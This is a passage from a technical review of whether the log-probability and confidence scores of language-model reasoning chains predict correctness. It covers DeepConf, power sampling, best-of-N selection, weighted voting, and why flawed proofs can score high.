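The best results are striking, but the average gain is about 1.5 points, and the filter lowers accuracy on some combinations. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions on which the model is confident in a wrong answer. Weighting the votes without discarding any chains leaves the average at 83.0%, so all the gain comes from discarding chains. Scoring chains by their lowest window beats scoring them by the plain mean by only half a point on average. AIME has 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 points. The reported figures average 64 repetitions, but each repetition draws from the same pool of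 chains for the same few questions.

The stricter online version of DeepConf used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than majority voting with 512 chains. Part of the saving comes from the agreement rule, not the confidence threshold. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, majority voting used 200 million tokens. Stopping weak chains reduced this to 140 million, and adding the agreement rule reduced it to 66 million. In the more lenient version, stopping weak chains saved only 6 million tokens, and the agreement rule saved another 106 million. Majority voting could use a similar rule without token probabilities.

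### An audit of DeepConf against chain length

DeepConf's score does not correct for the length of a chain. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa asked how much of the score's ranking is just a ranking by length. Mallappa used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, to sample 16 chains for each of 500 problems, or 8,000 chains in total. Of these problems, 200 came from MATH500 and 300 from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

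Mallappa avoided the two difficulties described above by computing the AUROC within each problem, so that a correct chain is compared only with incorrect chains for the same question, and by leaving out chains that reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without an answer. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts the score from the logarithm of chain length, then ranked the chains by their actual score minus the predicted score.

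| AUROC within problems | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf, lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| DeepConf after removing length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

On MATH500, ranking by shortness beats DeepConf by 0.130, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.257. On GSM8K the two are level. Once the effect of length is removed, DeepConf's score is no better than chance on either benchmark, and neither is the mean confidence of the whole chain. The interval for the MATH500 result runs from 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest remaining signal is possible. The GSM8K interval is narrower, from 0.463 to 0.575.

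Path length affects the score because the score takes the minimum of a windowed average, and a longer chain gives that average more chances to be low, just as the lowest of twenty dice rolls is usually lower than the lowest of three. Token confidence drifts slowly, with high and low stretches that can outlast a window, so averaging doesn't smooth them out and the minimum keeps falling as the chain grows. If token confidences were independent, averaging 2,048 of them would shrink their random variation by a factor of about 45, and every window would have nearly the same average, so length would hardly matter.

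Mallappa tested this explanation within single chains, so that differences between good and bad chains couldn't affect the result. As the scored part of a MATH500 chain grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest window score fell by 0.74 on average. Shuffling the chain's token confidences, which keeps every value but removes the slow drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. A third version kept the strength of the slow and fast fluctuations but randomized their timing. Its lowest window score fell by 1.10, so drift of this kind is enough to produce the whole effect.

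A comparison among correct MATH500 chains supports the same conclusion. Their lowest-window confidence has a rank correlation of −0.50 with length, compared with only −0.08 for their mean confidence. On GSM8K, 75% of the answered chains are shorter than one window, so their lowest-window confidence is just their mean confidence. Mean confidence itself falls with length on GSM8K, which the drift can't explain.

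The audit did find a weak signal that length doesn't explain. Confidence fluctuates more from one token to the next in incorrect chains. A score based on this fluctuation keeps an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks after the effect of length is removed, which is too low to improve the vote. Words such as "Wait" are also slightly more common in incorrect chains. Confidence drops sharply at these words and then recovers over about 50 tokens.

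Filtering by any of the scores before voting gave no consistent gain in accuracy. MATH500 had almost no room for improvement, because the majority vote was right on 92.0% of the problems and at least one of the 16 chains was right on 92.5%. GSM8K had more room, since the corresponding figures were 91.0% and 98.0%. Mallappa also simulated early stopping on the finished chains. With half the tokens, sampling fewer chains gave 90.0% accuracy on MATH500, while the best stopping rule gave 88.4%. On GSM8K, all the methods were within 0.6 percentage points of each other.

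These results come from one small model and two fairly easy benchmarks, and only 31 MATH500 problems had both correct and incorrect answers to compare. Fu and colleagues used models of 8 to 120 billion parameters and harder questions, so the audit doesn't refute their gains, but it leaves open where those gains come from. Ranking their chains by length and keeping the shortest 10% would be a simple way to test this.

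The audit also examined token confidence, not summed log-probability. But the sum depends on length even more directly than a windowed minimum does, so it needs the same comparison with a plain ranking by length.

### When a search shortens the reasoning

A search can also shorten chains as it generates them, by favouring prefixes that end early. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, argue that this can be an advantage, because reasoning models often continue long after reaching the answer. In one of their examples, a model derived the correct answer within 500 tokens and then wrote another 452. They also cite a result for QwQ-32B, a much larger model than the one in Mallappa's audit. On competition problems, its shortest responses were right 2 percentage points more often than randomly chosen ones.

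They ran a token-level search with two different scores for deciding which prefixes to keep:

$$\phi_k=\log P(y_k\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1}),\qquad \Phi_k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i.$$

The small $\phi$ is the log-probability of the newest token alone, and the capital $\Phi$ is the mean log-probability of the whole prefix. The search extends each of $m$ prefixes by its $2m$ most probable next tokens. It ends a chain of reasoning when the chain's closing marker appears among these tokens. A stricter setting accepts the marker only if it ranks in the top half of them. The model then writes its answer greedily.

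The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 problems from MATH-500, with $m=4$.

| Method | Closing marker | Accuracy | Mean response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | sampled | 84% | 3,419 |
| Newest token, $\phi$ | any of the $2m$ | 79% | 2,129 |
| Newest token, $\phi$ | top half only | 89% | 2,609 |
| Mean of prefix, $\Phi$ | any of the $2m$ | 92% | 2,609 |
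| Mean of prefix, $\Phi$ | top half only | 91% | 2,632 |

The harmful collapse in length occurs with $\phi$, which scores only the newest token. Accuracy fell quickly as the search widened and responses got shorter. With $\Phi$, wider searches also produced shorter responses, but accuracy rose. Huang and colleagues found that when the closing marker appeared in a search with $\Phi$, it ranked first among the candidates. They conclude that models assign high confidence to short, effective chains that ordinary sampling tends to miss.

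This is better evidence for the summed log-probability than the definition suggests. Since a token-level search compares prefixes of equal length, pruning by $\Phi$ is the same as pruning by the sum. The search also returns the first chain to reach the closing marker, so it never compares finished chains of different lengths.

The mechanism resembles the one in machine translation, where a wider beam also reached an end marker sooner. The outcome here was the opposite, probably because these models write a lot of text they don't need, so stopping early does less harm than it does in translation.

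The comparison in the table uses only 100 problems, and random sampling at temperature 1 is a weak baseline because it often selects improbable tokens. Huang and colleagues also compared their search with greedy decoding, for two 1.5-billion-parameter models on two benchmarks. Widening the search still raised accuracy and shortened responses, though both effects gradually levelled off.

A later version samples whole reasoning steps and ranks the prefixes by $\Phi$. It supplied two of every eight solutions in further training. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 91.6% with 3,871 tokens to 93.0% with 2,141. The same training without the search gave 92.0% with 3,219 tokens. With whole steps, $\Phi$ is no longer equivalent to the sum, and it may favour long steps, as the mean did when used to select training data. The training results don't show whether the sum would have done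 better or worse.

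## Whether more probable paths are more often correct

The second premise of the argument for pruning is that, among paths for the same question, more probable ones are more often correct. Much of the published evidence instead compares paths for different questions, where a score can correlate with correctness simply because some questions are harder than others. The invented scores below show an extreme case, with five paths for each of two questions.

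| Question | Scores of correct paths | Scores of incorrect paths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −8, −9, −11, −12 | −10 | 0.50 |
| Hard | −30 | −28, −29, −31, −32 | 0.50 |
| Both together | all five | all five | 0.80 |

Within each question, the correlation between score and correctness is zero. Pooling the ten paths gives a correlation of 0.59 and an AUROC of 0.80, because most of the correct paths belong to the easy question, where scores are about 20 points higher. The score could help an engineer decide which question to send to a person for checking, but not which paths to prune. The top-scoring path is correct for the easy question and incorrect for the hard one, so best-of-N gets half the questions right. Choosing a path at random does equally well on average, with an 80% chance of being correct on the easy question and 20% on the hard one.

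The law of total covariance separates the two effects. Let $S$ be a path's score, and let $C$ be 1 if the path is correct and 0 if not. Then, over all questions $q$,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,C)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\operatorname{Cov}(S,C\mid q)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}_q\big(\mathbb{E}[S\mid q],\,\mathbb{E}[C\mid q]\big).$$

The first term is the average covariance within a question, and the second comes from differences between questions. In the example, the first is 0 and the second is 3. Only the first matters for pruning, because all the prefixes in a beam are partial answers to the same question.

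### Choosing the most probable of many samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) provide the most favourable early evidence in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They tested seven models, six of them open, on school-level word problems, competition mathematics, true-or-false logic questions, and college biology, physics and chemistry. For each question, they sampled 50 responses of up to 512 tokens at temperature 1 and selected the one with the highest summed log-probability.

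This best-of-N selection beat a single random sample for every pair of model and task. It beat greedy decoding for only some pairs, though these included at least one task for every model and at least one model for every task.

These results bear on the premise because best-of-N chooses among responses to the same question. But a single sample at temperature 1 is a weak baseline. A long response sampled this way will probably include a few improbable tokens, and any of them can lead the reasoning into an error. Picking the most probable of 50 responses avoids most of these errors, and greedy decoding does so with only one response. The experiment is therefore good evidence that very improbable paths are worse than the rest, but weaker evidence that the score can rank the others.

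Huang, Block and colleagues also compared the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect responses for four pairs of model and task. In each pair, the correct responses stochastically dominate the incorrect ones, meaning that the share of correct responses above any threshold is at least as large as the share of incorrect ones. The comparison pools the responses to all the questions in a benchmark before dividing them into correct and incorrect. The invented scores above show the same dominance, although they don't help in choosing a path.

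Accuracy usually stopped improving after 10 or 20 samples, and sometimes fell as the number grew. Huang, Block and colleagues give two reasons for the falls. Some models were too weak at the task for their probabilities to be a good signal, and in other cases the sum favoured short responses that skipped the reasoning, as with GPT-3.5 on the word problems. Majority voting and ranking by the mean log-probability both generally brought larger gains over greedy decoding than ranking by the sum. For most questions, at least one of the 50 responses was correct, so a better score could raise accuracy considerably. On multiple-choice questions, though, 50 responses would usually include the correct option even if the model were guessing.

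### Power sampling

Best-of-N finds a probable path by generating many and discarding all but one. Power sampling, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, introduced for language models, aims to draw probable paths directly. It replaces the model's distribution over whole paths by

$$p_\alpha(y\mid q)=\frac{P(y\mid q)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'}P(y'\mid q)^{\alpha}},\qquad \alpha>1.$$

With $\alpha=4$, a path that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

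A low temperature also favours probable text, but it works on one token at a time. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, a model writes the two-token text "ab" with a probability of 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with 0.3 each, so the first token is "b" with a probability of 0.6. At a temperature of 0.25, the model starts with "b" even more often and writes "ab" only 16% of the time. Power sampling with $\alpha=4$ works on complete texts and writes "ab" 61% of the time. In reasoning, power sampling should therefore favour a first step with one very probable continuation over a step with many less probable ones.

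Whether this improves accuracy depends on the premise under test. Zenn and Geiping derive how the average of any property of a path changes with $\alpha$. For correctness, their result becomes

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\alpha}[C]=\operatorname{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\big(C,\log P(y\mid q)\big).$$

Raising $\alpha$ slightly thus makes a correct answer to a question more likely exactly when correctness and summed log-probability have positive covariance among the paths for that question.

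No one can compute the sum over all possible paths, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens and then makes ten attempts to revise the text. In each attempt, it rewrites everything after a random position. The algorithm then accepts the new version or keeps the old one, based on the two versions' probabilities, corrected for how likely the model was to propose each. After the ten attempts, the model adds another block and repeats the process. On competition problems, this takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

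The table shows the percentage of correct answers. HumanEval contains programming tasks, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The last column shows the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, without power sampling.

| Model and benchmark | Base sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
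| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

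Power sampling beats base sampling by about 21 points on average, but lowering the temperature alone achieves about two thirds of that gain. Power sampling's advantage over low-temperature sampling ranges from 1.5 to 14.7 points. Accuracy was highest at $\alpha=4$ but varied little above $\alpha=2$. Karan and Du caution that maximising probability is not necessarily best for reasoning.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with three newer base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and a limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH500, power sampling raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. Given eight attempts at each of the 500 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 400 at least once with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Its gain therefore came mainly from succeeding more reliably on problems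 it could already solve.

Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain on the harder AIME competition problems. Power sampling lowered their 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 problems from 20.0% to 16.7%. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Favouring probable text can lead a model to repeat itself.

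*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that these algorithms fail to converge to the power distribution and instead act as a search for probable text. A training method that approximates the distribution more faithfully gave only modest gains, which varied by model, and sometimes produced outputs of degenerate length. Best-of-N did as well or better. By the identity above, the small gains from more faithful sampling suggest that the covariance within questions is small on average, at least for the models in that study.

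### Four levels of comparison

Zenn and Geiping measured the relation between probability and correctness most thoroughly. They tested eight versions of Qwen3, four of Qwen2.5 and two of Olmo 3, which makes 14 models, although the paper gives the total as 12 in one place. Half are base models and half are post-trained, and none has more than 8 billion parameters. The main experiments limit each response to 3,072 tokens and switch off Qwen3's long reasoning mode, so they provide little evidence about reasoning models.

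The study covers eight decoding methods. Four change the distribution for each token: low-temperature sampling and three methods that exclude improbable tokens in different ways. Two others, beam search and best-of-N, look for the most probable path. The remaining two are faster approximations of power sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends a group of paths in parallel and repeatedly replaces low-weight paths with copies of high-weight ones. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates how probable the continuations of several candidate blocks are by generating some of them.

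The six benchmarks are MATH500, HumanEval, GPQA, MMLU (academic subjects), MedQA (medical exam questions) and IFEval (following formatting instructions). Each contributes at most 500 prompts. Different comparisons hold different factors fixed.

| Held fixed | What varies | Relation between log-probability and correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Model, benchmark, method and its settings | The question | Mostly positive, strongest on MATH500 |
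| Model, benchmark and method | A setting of the method | Inconsistent, with positive and negative cases about equally common |
| Model and benchmark | The decoding method | Inconsistent |
| Model, method, settings and question | The sampled response | Centred on zero, except on MATH500 |

Across questions, the correlation depended mainly on the benchmark and on whether the model was base or post-trained, and little on the decoding method. Post-trained models had mostly positive correlations. Base models varied more, and their correlations were negative on IFEval, so responses that followed the instructions tended to be less probable than those that did not.

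Zenn and Geiping sorted responses into ten groups by log-probability and correlated each group's average score with its accuracy. For one model on MATH500, the correlation was nearly perfect, but this exaggerates how well the score separates individual responses. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so the correlation can be near one even when the scores of correct and incorrect responses overlap heavily. Rank correlations for individual responses had the same pattern but were less extreme.

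The next two comparisons test whether making a model's output more probable improves accuracy. Changing a method's settings to make its output more probable raised accuracy about as often as it lowered it. No method reliably beat sampling at a temperature of 0.25, even when Zenn and Geiping used the answers to pick each method's best setting. The power samplers reliably found more probable paths, but those paths were not always more accurate. Methods that exclude improbable tokens often produced paths that were less probable but more accurate.

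The beam search results do not test pruning by summed log-probability, because the software that Zenn and Geiping used normalizes beam search scores by length. The search returned unusually long paths, which had low summed log-probabilities and were often wrong. By mean log-probability, many of its paths rank as more probable than those from low-temperature sampling. The search also kept at most three prefixes. Best-of-N and the power samplers are therefore better evidence about the sum.

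The fourth comparison tests the premise most directly. For each question, Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 responses at a temperature of 0.25 and computed the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness. Within a benchmark, these correlations were spread roughly evenly around zero, except on MATH500, where the average was clearly positive. On the other five benchmarks, the more probable of two responses to the same question was about equally likely to be the better or the worse one.

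An average correlation of zero could mean that probability is uninformative on every question, or that it helps on some and misleads on others. The experiment can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because with 32 responses, chance alone gives correlations a standard deviation of about 0.18.

The low temperature may also have weakened the correlation. At 0.25, the model rarely selects an improbable token, so the 32 responses probably differ much less in probability than samples at temperature 1 would. That would reconcile this result with the success of best-of-N in the experiments by Huang, Block and colleagues, who sampled at temperature 1. The score can be good at rejecting paths that go wrong but add little when a low temperature already prevents most of them.

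Differences in length could also hide a relation between probability and correctness. Zenn and Geiping repeated the first three comparisons with the mean log-probability. The correlations across questions hardly changed, and the comparisons of settings and methods remained inconsistent. Zenn and Geiping do not report the same check for responses to a single question, where it would matter most for pruning.

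Both useful kinds of correlation rise with accuracy. Across benchmarks, models and methods, the between-question correlation itself correlates with accuracy, at 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. The within-question correlation also tends to be more positive when more of the 32 responses are correct, though the values vary widely. This fits with Huang, Block and colleagues, who traced failures of best-of-N to weak models, and with Zhang and colleagues, who found that power sampling helped on MATH500 but not on AIME. The score is thus most useful on questions the model already answers well, where a random path would usually be right anyway.

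The same limit applies when researchers train a model on its own most probable responses. Huang, Block and colleagues did this with 50 samples per prompt. At the best checkpoint of each training run, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose 19% relative to greedy decoding on competition mathematics but only 2% on school-level word problems. Zenn and Geiping found frequent improvements on MATH500 and mixed results elsewhere.

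### Weighted votes and wider beams

Weighting votes by probability should help little if probability does not separate right from wrong responses to the same question. Zenn and Geiping found that, with samples drawn at low temperature, probability-weighted voting often did worse than plain majority voting on MATH500, GPQA and MMLU. Voting among samples from *Power-SMC* improved accuracy on MATH500 but mostly reduced it on the other two benchmarks.

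Wang and colleagues had reported an early version of this result in 2022 with a much larger model, Google's PaLM-540B, which has 540 billion parameters. They sampled 40 paths per question and compared several ways of combining the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each method. "Probability weights" means that each vote counts in proportion to the probability of the whole path, and "normalized weights" means that it counts in proportion to the exponential of the mean log-probability.

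| Benchmark | Greedy decoding | Probability weights | Normalized weights | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 59.9 | 74.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiArith | 94.7 | 92.2 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| AQuA | 35.8 | 38.2 | 48.0 | 48.3 |
| SVAMP | 79.0 | 76.2 | 86.8 | 86.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0 | 76.2 | 80.7 | 80.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2 | 83.5 | 88.7 | 88.7 |

Normalized weighting matches majority voting because it gives every path about the same weight. Wang and colleagues found that, after normalization, the paths were "similarly likely" under the model. For example, two 100-token paths with summed log-probabilities of −20 and −25 have normalized weights of 0.82 and 0.78. Without normalization, the first path counts 148 times as much as the second. A few paths can then decide the vote, which makes the method resemble best-of-N. Unnormalized weighting was worse than greedy decoding on four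 of the six benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores the number of votes and picks the answer whose paths have the highest average weight, so one path with an unusually high weight can beat thirty ordinary ones. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 22.1% with normalized weights and 56.3% with probability weights. Normalization therefore helped the weighted vote mainly by making the weights nearly equal, not by ranking answers better. They conclude that the model is poorly calibrated and cannot distinguish well between correct and wrong solutions, though the second problem is one of discrimination rather than calibration.

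Majority voting also depends on the model's probabilities, but the share of samples that reach an answer estimates the total probability of all the paths that lead to it. If a model has 30 paths to the answer 5, each with a probability of 0.01, and one path to 6 with a probability of 0.05, the total is 0.30 for 5 and 0.05 for 6. Ranking single paths still puts 6 first, because its one path is more probable than any path to 5.

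Wang and colleagues tested such a ranking on code-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model. When they returned the answer from the most probable sampled path, accuracy improved as they sampled more paths, but by much less than with majority voting over the same number of paths.

They also compared majority voting with token-level beam search on UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The width in the table is the number of prefixes kept in beam search or the number of paths sampled for majority voting.

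| Benchmark and method | Width 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, top path from beam search | 23.6 | 19.3 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| AQuA, majority vote over samples | 19.7 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
| MultiArith, top path from beam search | 10.7 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| MultiArith, majority vote over samples | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.3 | 13.7 | 14.7 |

On AQuA, widening the beam cut accuracy by more than half, to 10.2%. Random guessing would score about 20% on AQuA's five-option questions, which suggests that many of the top-ranked paths ended without a usable answer. On MultiArith, widening the beam made little difference. UL2 was weak at both tasks, and the later studies also give reason to expect probability to be a poor guide when a model is weak at a task.

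Wang and colleagues also took a majority vote over the paths from beam search instead of returning the top path. With a beam width of 40, voting raised accuracy from 10.2% to 24.2% on AQuA, but only from 10.5% to 10.8% on MultiArith. So on AQuA, the search was finding correct answers, but the score ranked incorrect paths above them.

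## Why a path with faulty logic can score high

The score could rank incorrect paths above correct ones on AQuA because each token's log-probability depends only on how predictable the token is, not on whether the step is valid. At least four mechanisms can cause this misranking.

### Wording can outweigh logic

Suppose a model adding 3 and 2 gives the correct digit, 5, a probability of 0.6 and a wrong digit, 6, a probability of 0.3. Writing 6 instead of 5 lowers the score by ln(0.6/0.3) = 0.69. Suppose also that the model can open the sentence with "So", at a probability of 0.4, or with "Consequently", at 0.02. Choosing "Consequently" lowers the score by ln(0.4/0.02) = 3.0. A sentence with "So" and the wrong digit is therefore ten times as probable as one with "Consequently" and the right digit.

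*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives examples from real text, scored by a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. A passage made up of repetitions and a well-formed passage with very simple vocabulary and structure had the lowest perplexities. Subordinate clauses and richer vocabulary raised perplexity. A short, well-formed passage that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest perplexity.

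### A mistake lowers the score only once

The model scores each token given everything before it, including earlier mistakes. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a hunter who killed 10 wolves and 15 cougars last night. Today he killed three fewer cougars than last night, and three times as many wolves as cougars. The model wrote that he killed 3 × 3 = 9 wolves today, instead of 3 × 12 = 36. It then correctly worked out that he killed 12 cougars, added 9 and 12 to get 21, and added last night's 25 animals to get 46 instead of the correct total, 73.

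Only the line about the wolves contains a mistake. Once the 9 is in the text, the remaining additions are correct and easy to predict, so they probably score about as well as the matching lines of a correct solution.

Differences in wording keep accumulating as a path grows. Suppose they shift each token's log-probability at random, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a mistake lowers a path's total by 0.69, whatever its length. The path without the mistake then scores higher 59% of the time when both paths have 20 tokens, but only 52% of the time when both have 400.

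### Familiar mistakes are probable

Some errors are common in the text that models learn from. Many people believe that a coin is due to land on tails after five heads, for example, and a model trained on their writing may give that claim a fairly high probability. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that language models do much worse on counterintuitive probability problems than on standard exercises, although many of the counterintuitive ones need only elementary mathematics. The study attributes this to phrasing that triggers familiar strategies and superficial associations. A model that follows such a strategy can be wrong from its first line even though every token it writes is probable.

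Li and colleagues traced this kind of influence to the training text. They used the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 because its training data is public and searchable. For a given token, they took the model's 20 most probable candidates at that position and counted how often each one follows the same preceding words in the training data. The rank correlation between these counts and the model's probabilities measures how closely the model follows local word patterns. In one case, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote that "pitanga" was "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is frequent in the training data, and the correlation was 0.81.

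Two similar correlations measure the influence of words in the question and of words earlier in the answer. The local correlation was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens in ordinary school-level word problems, and for 44% to 67% across all the tasks and conditions. One of the three has to be the highest even when all are weak, so these figures do not mean that memorization caused 67% of the errors.

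Li and colleagues also rewrote the word problems with larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers, which reduced accuracy from 82.0% to 25.6%. Correct steps followed frequent patterns more closely than incorrect steps did on the original problems, but the reverse was true on the rewritten ones. This suggests that frequent patterns, though a useful guide on familiar problems, are misleading on unfamiliar ones.

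### One argument has many wordings

"Each cat is a carnivore", "Every cat is a carnivore", "All cats are carnivores" and "Cats are carnivores" all state the same rule. A proof that uses five such rules can therefore appear in 4⁵ = 1,024 wordings. If they are all equally probable, each wording's summed log-probability is 6.9 below the log of the proof's total probability. A wrong proof with only one wording doesn't have its probability split, so it can outrank every wording of a correct proof whose total probability is much higher. If both proofs have the same number of equally probable wordings, the split doesn't change their order.

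### Wrong proofs that outscore correct ones

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, studied proofs of this kind. They generated questions from chains of rules about invented categories, such as "Every zumpus is a numpus", so that a model could not rely on world knowledge. A program translated each sentence of the model's answer into formal logic and checked whether it followed from earlier sentences.

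The strongest model tested was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022. In proofs that needed five rules, 93.2% of its steps were valid under the rules of the exercise. Its wrong proofs most often failed at a step that was valid but led away from the goal. Even a perfect validity check would not have flagged such a step.

In one problem, the task was to decide whether Polly, an impus, is angry. The correct proof follows the rules from impus to yumpus and then uses "Each yumpus is angry". One wrong proof also reached yumpus, but it continued through three more categories and then used a made-up rule, "Rompuses are not angry". Its mean log-probability was −0.022, higher than the correct proof's −0.047. Another wrong proof had −0.073, so the correct proof ranked between the two.

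The higher-scoring wrong proof has about 1.6 times as many words as the correct one. If the ratio of tokens is the same, the wrong proof also has the higher summed log-probability. The correct proof would have the higher sum only if the wrong one had more than 2.1 times as many tokens.

Saparov and He found the same scoring error in other questions that the model got wrong, and concluded that searching for more probable proofs, such as with beam search, would not help. They based this on examples they inspected, and do not say how often a wrong proof scored higher.

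To see whether their findings held beyond greedy decoding, they tried a method that pools different wordings of the same proof. For each of 100 questions, they sampled 40 answers, grouped those that expressed the same proof, and added up the exponentials of the answers' mean log-probabilities in each group. In the Polly example, these exponentials lie between 0.93 and 0.98, so the method is close to a majority vote over proofs. The proof with the highest total was correct for 56% of the questions, compared with 54.5% under greedy decoding. This difference is not significant, so different wordings of the same proof explain few of this model's failures.

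### Whether confident chains reason better

Newer models differ in whether their most probable chains contain their best reasoning. Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Filtered Reasoning Score*, tested nine open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on six benchmarks. They sampled 16 chains per problem and measured each chain's confidence as the average probability of its least probable tokens. GPT-4o-mini rated the reasoning for coherence, usefulness, factual grounding and consistency. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

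| Model | Most confident 50% of chains | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 72.2 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 85.7 | 88.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 81.5 | 69.7 |

Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident chains reached the correct answer more often than any other model's (79.3%), but many gave a short solution and then repeated themselves. The repetition raised the confidence score and made the reasoning worse. Replacing that score with the mean log-probability barely changed the ranking of the nine models. Repetition can't raise the summed log-probability, so the sum avoids this fault.

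GPT-4o-mini had the correct answer when it rated the reasoning, which may have influenced its ratings. Pathak and colleagues also ranked chains from different problems together, so part of the pattern may come from differences between problems.

### Scoring steps without their context

If confidence scores work by detecting whether each step follows from the last, they should select worse answers when computed without the earlier steps. Kim and Kim (2026) tested this in *Reasoning or Fluency?* with best-of-N selection. They sampled ten paths per question from Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic. They selected a path by each of three scores: the mean log-probability, the entropy of the next-token distributions, and self-certainty, which measures how far those distributions are from uniform.

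Kim and Kim blocked the model's attention to the earlier steps, so that the log-probability of the $l$-th token of step $k$ became

$$\log P(w_{k,l}\mid q,w_{k,1},\dots,w_{k,l-1}).$$

A stricter version also hides the question $q$. In other tests, they shuffled the sentences of each path before scoring it, or scored it with a model of only 0.5 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five benchmarks and the three scores.

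| Generating model | Normal scoring | Earlier steps hidden | Question hidden too | Sentences shuffled | 0.5B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.66 | 49.41 | 48.29 | 48.40 | 47.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.05 | 28.69 | 27.37 | 29.01 | 29.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.88 | 31.88 | 32.21 | 32.96 | 31.59 |

Most of the changes are well under two points, and several are improvements. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly measure local fluency and how common a text is, not the logical links between steps.

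They report one exception, a drop of 6.9 points for Phi when the earlier steps are hidden. The drop is measured from a baseline of 38.78%, which appears only in their table for hidden steps. Phi's baseline in that table matches Qwen's to two decimal places on four of the five benchmarks, so it is almost certainly a copying error. Their tables for shuffling and for the small scorer give Phi's baseline as 31.88%, the value used above. With that baseline, hiding the earlier steps makes no difference to Phi's average.

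Two further tests used only Qwen's solutions to MATH-500. Paraphrasing every sentence reduced accuracy by 0.2 points (one question out of 500) for two of the scores and left the third unchanged. Cutting off the later part of each solution before scoring also did little harm. For the mean log-probability and entropy, accuracy even declined as the scored portion grew.

Averaging the three scores hides larger changes. On MATH-500, Llama's average was 36.0% with either scorer. But switching to the small scorer raised accuracy from 21.0% to 33.6% for the mean log-probability and lowered it from 46.2% to 38.0% for self-certainty. The next table separates the scores, averaging Kim and Kim's detailed results over the three models and five benchmarks.

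| Score | Normal scoring | Sentences shuffled | 0.5B scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 33.7 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| Entropy | 37.1 | 37.4 | 35.7 |
| Self-certainty | 38.7 | 38.3 | 36.5 |

Self-certainty and entropy select answers less accurately when the small model computes them, so they seem to use something that a larger model computes better. Mean log-probability, however, selects better answers when the small model computes it. Of the three measures, it is the closest to summed log-probability and the worst at selecting answers under normal scoring.

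### What selection accuracy can and cannot detect

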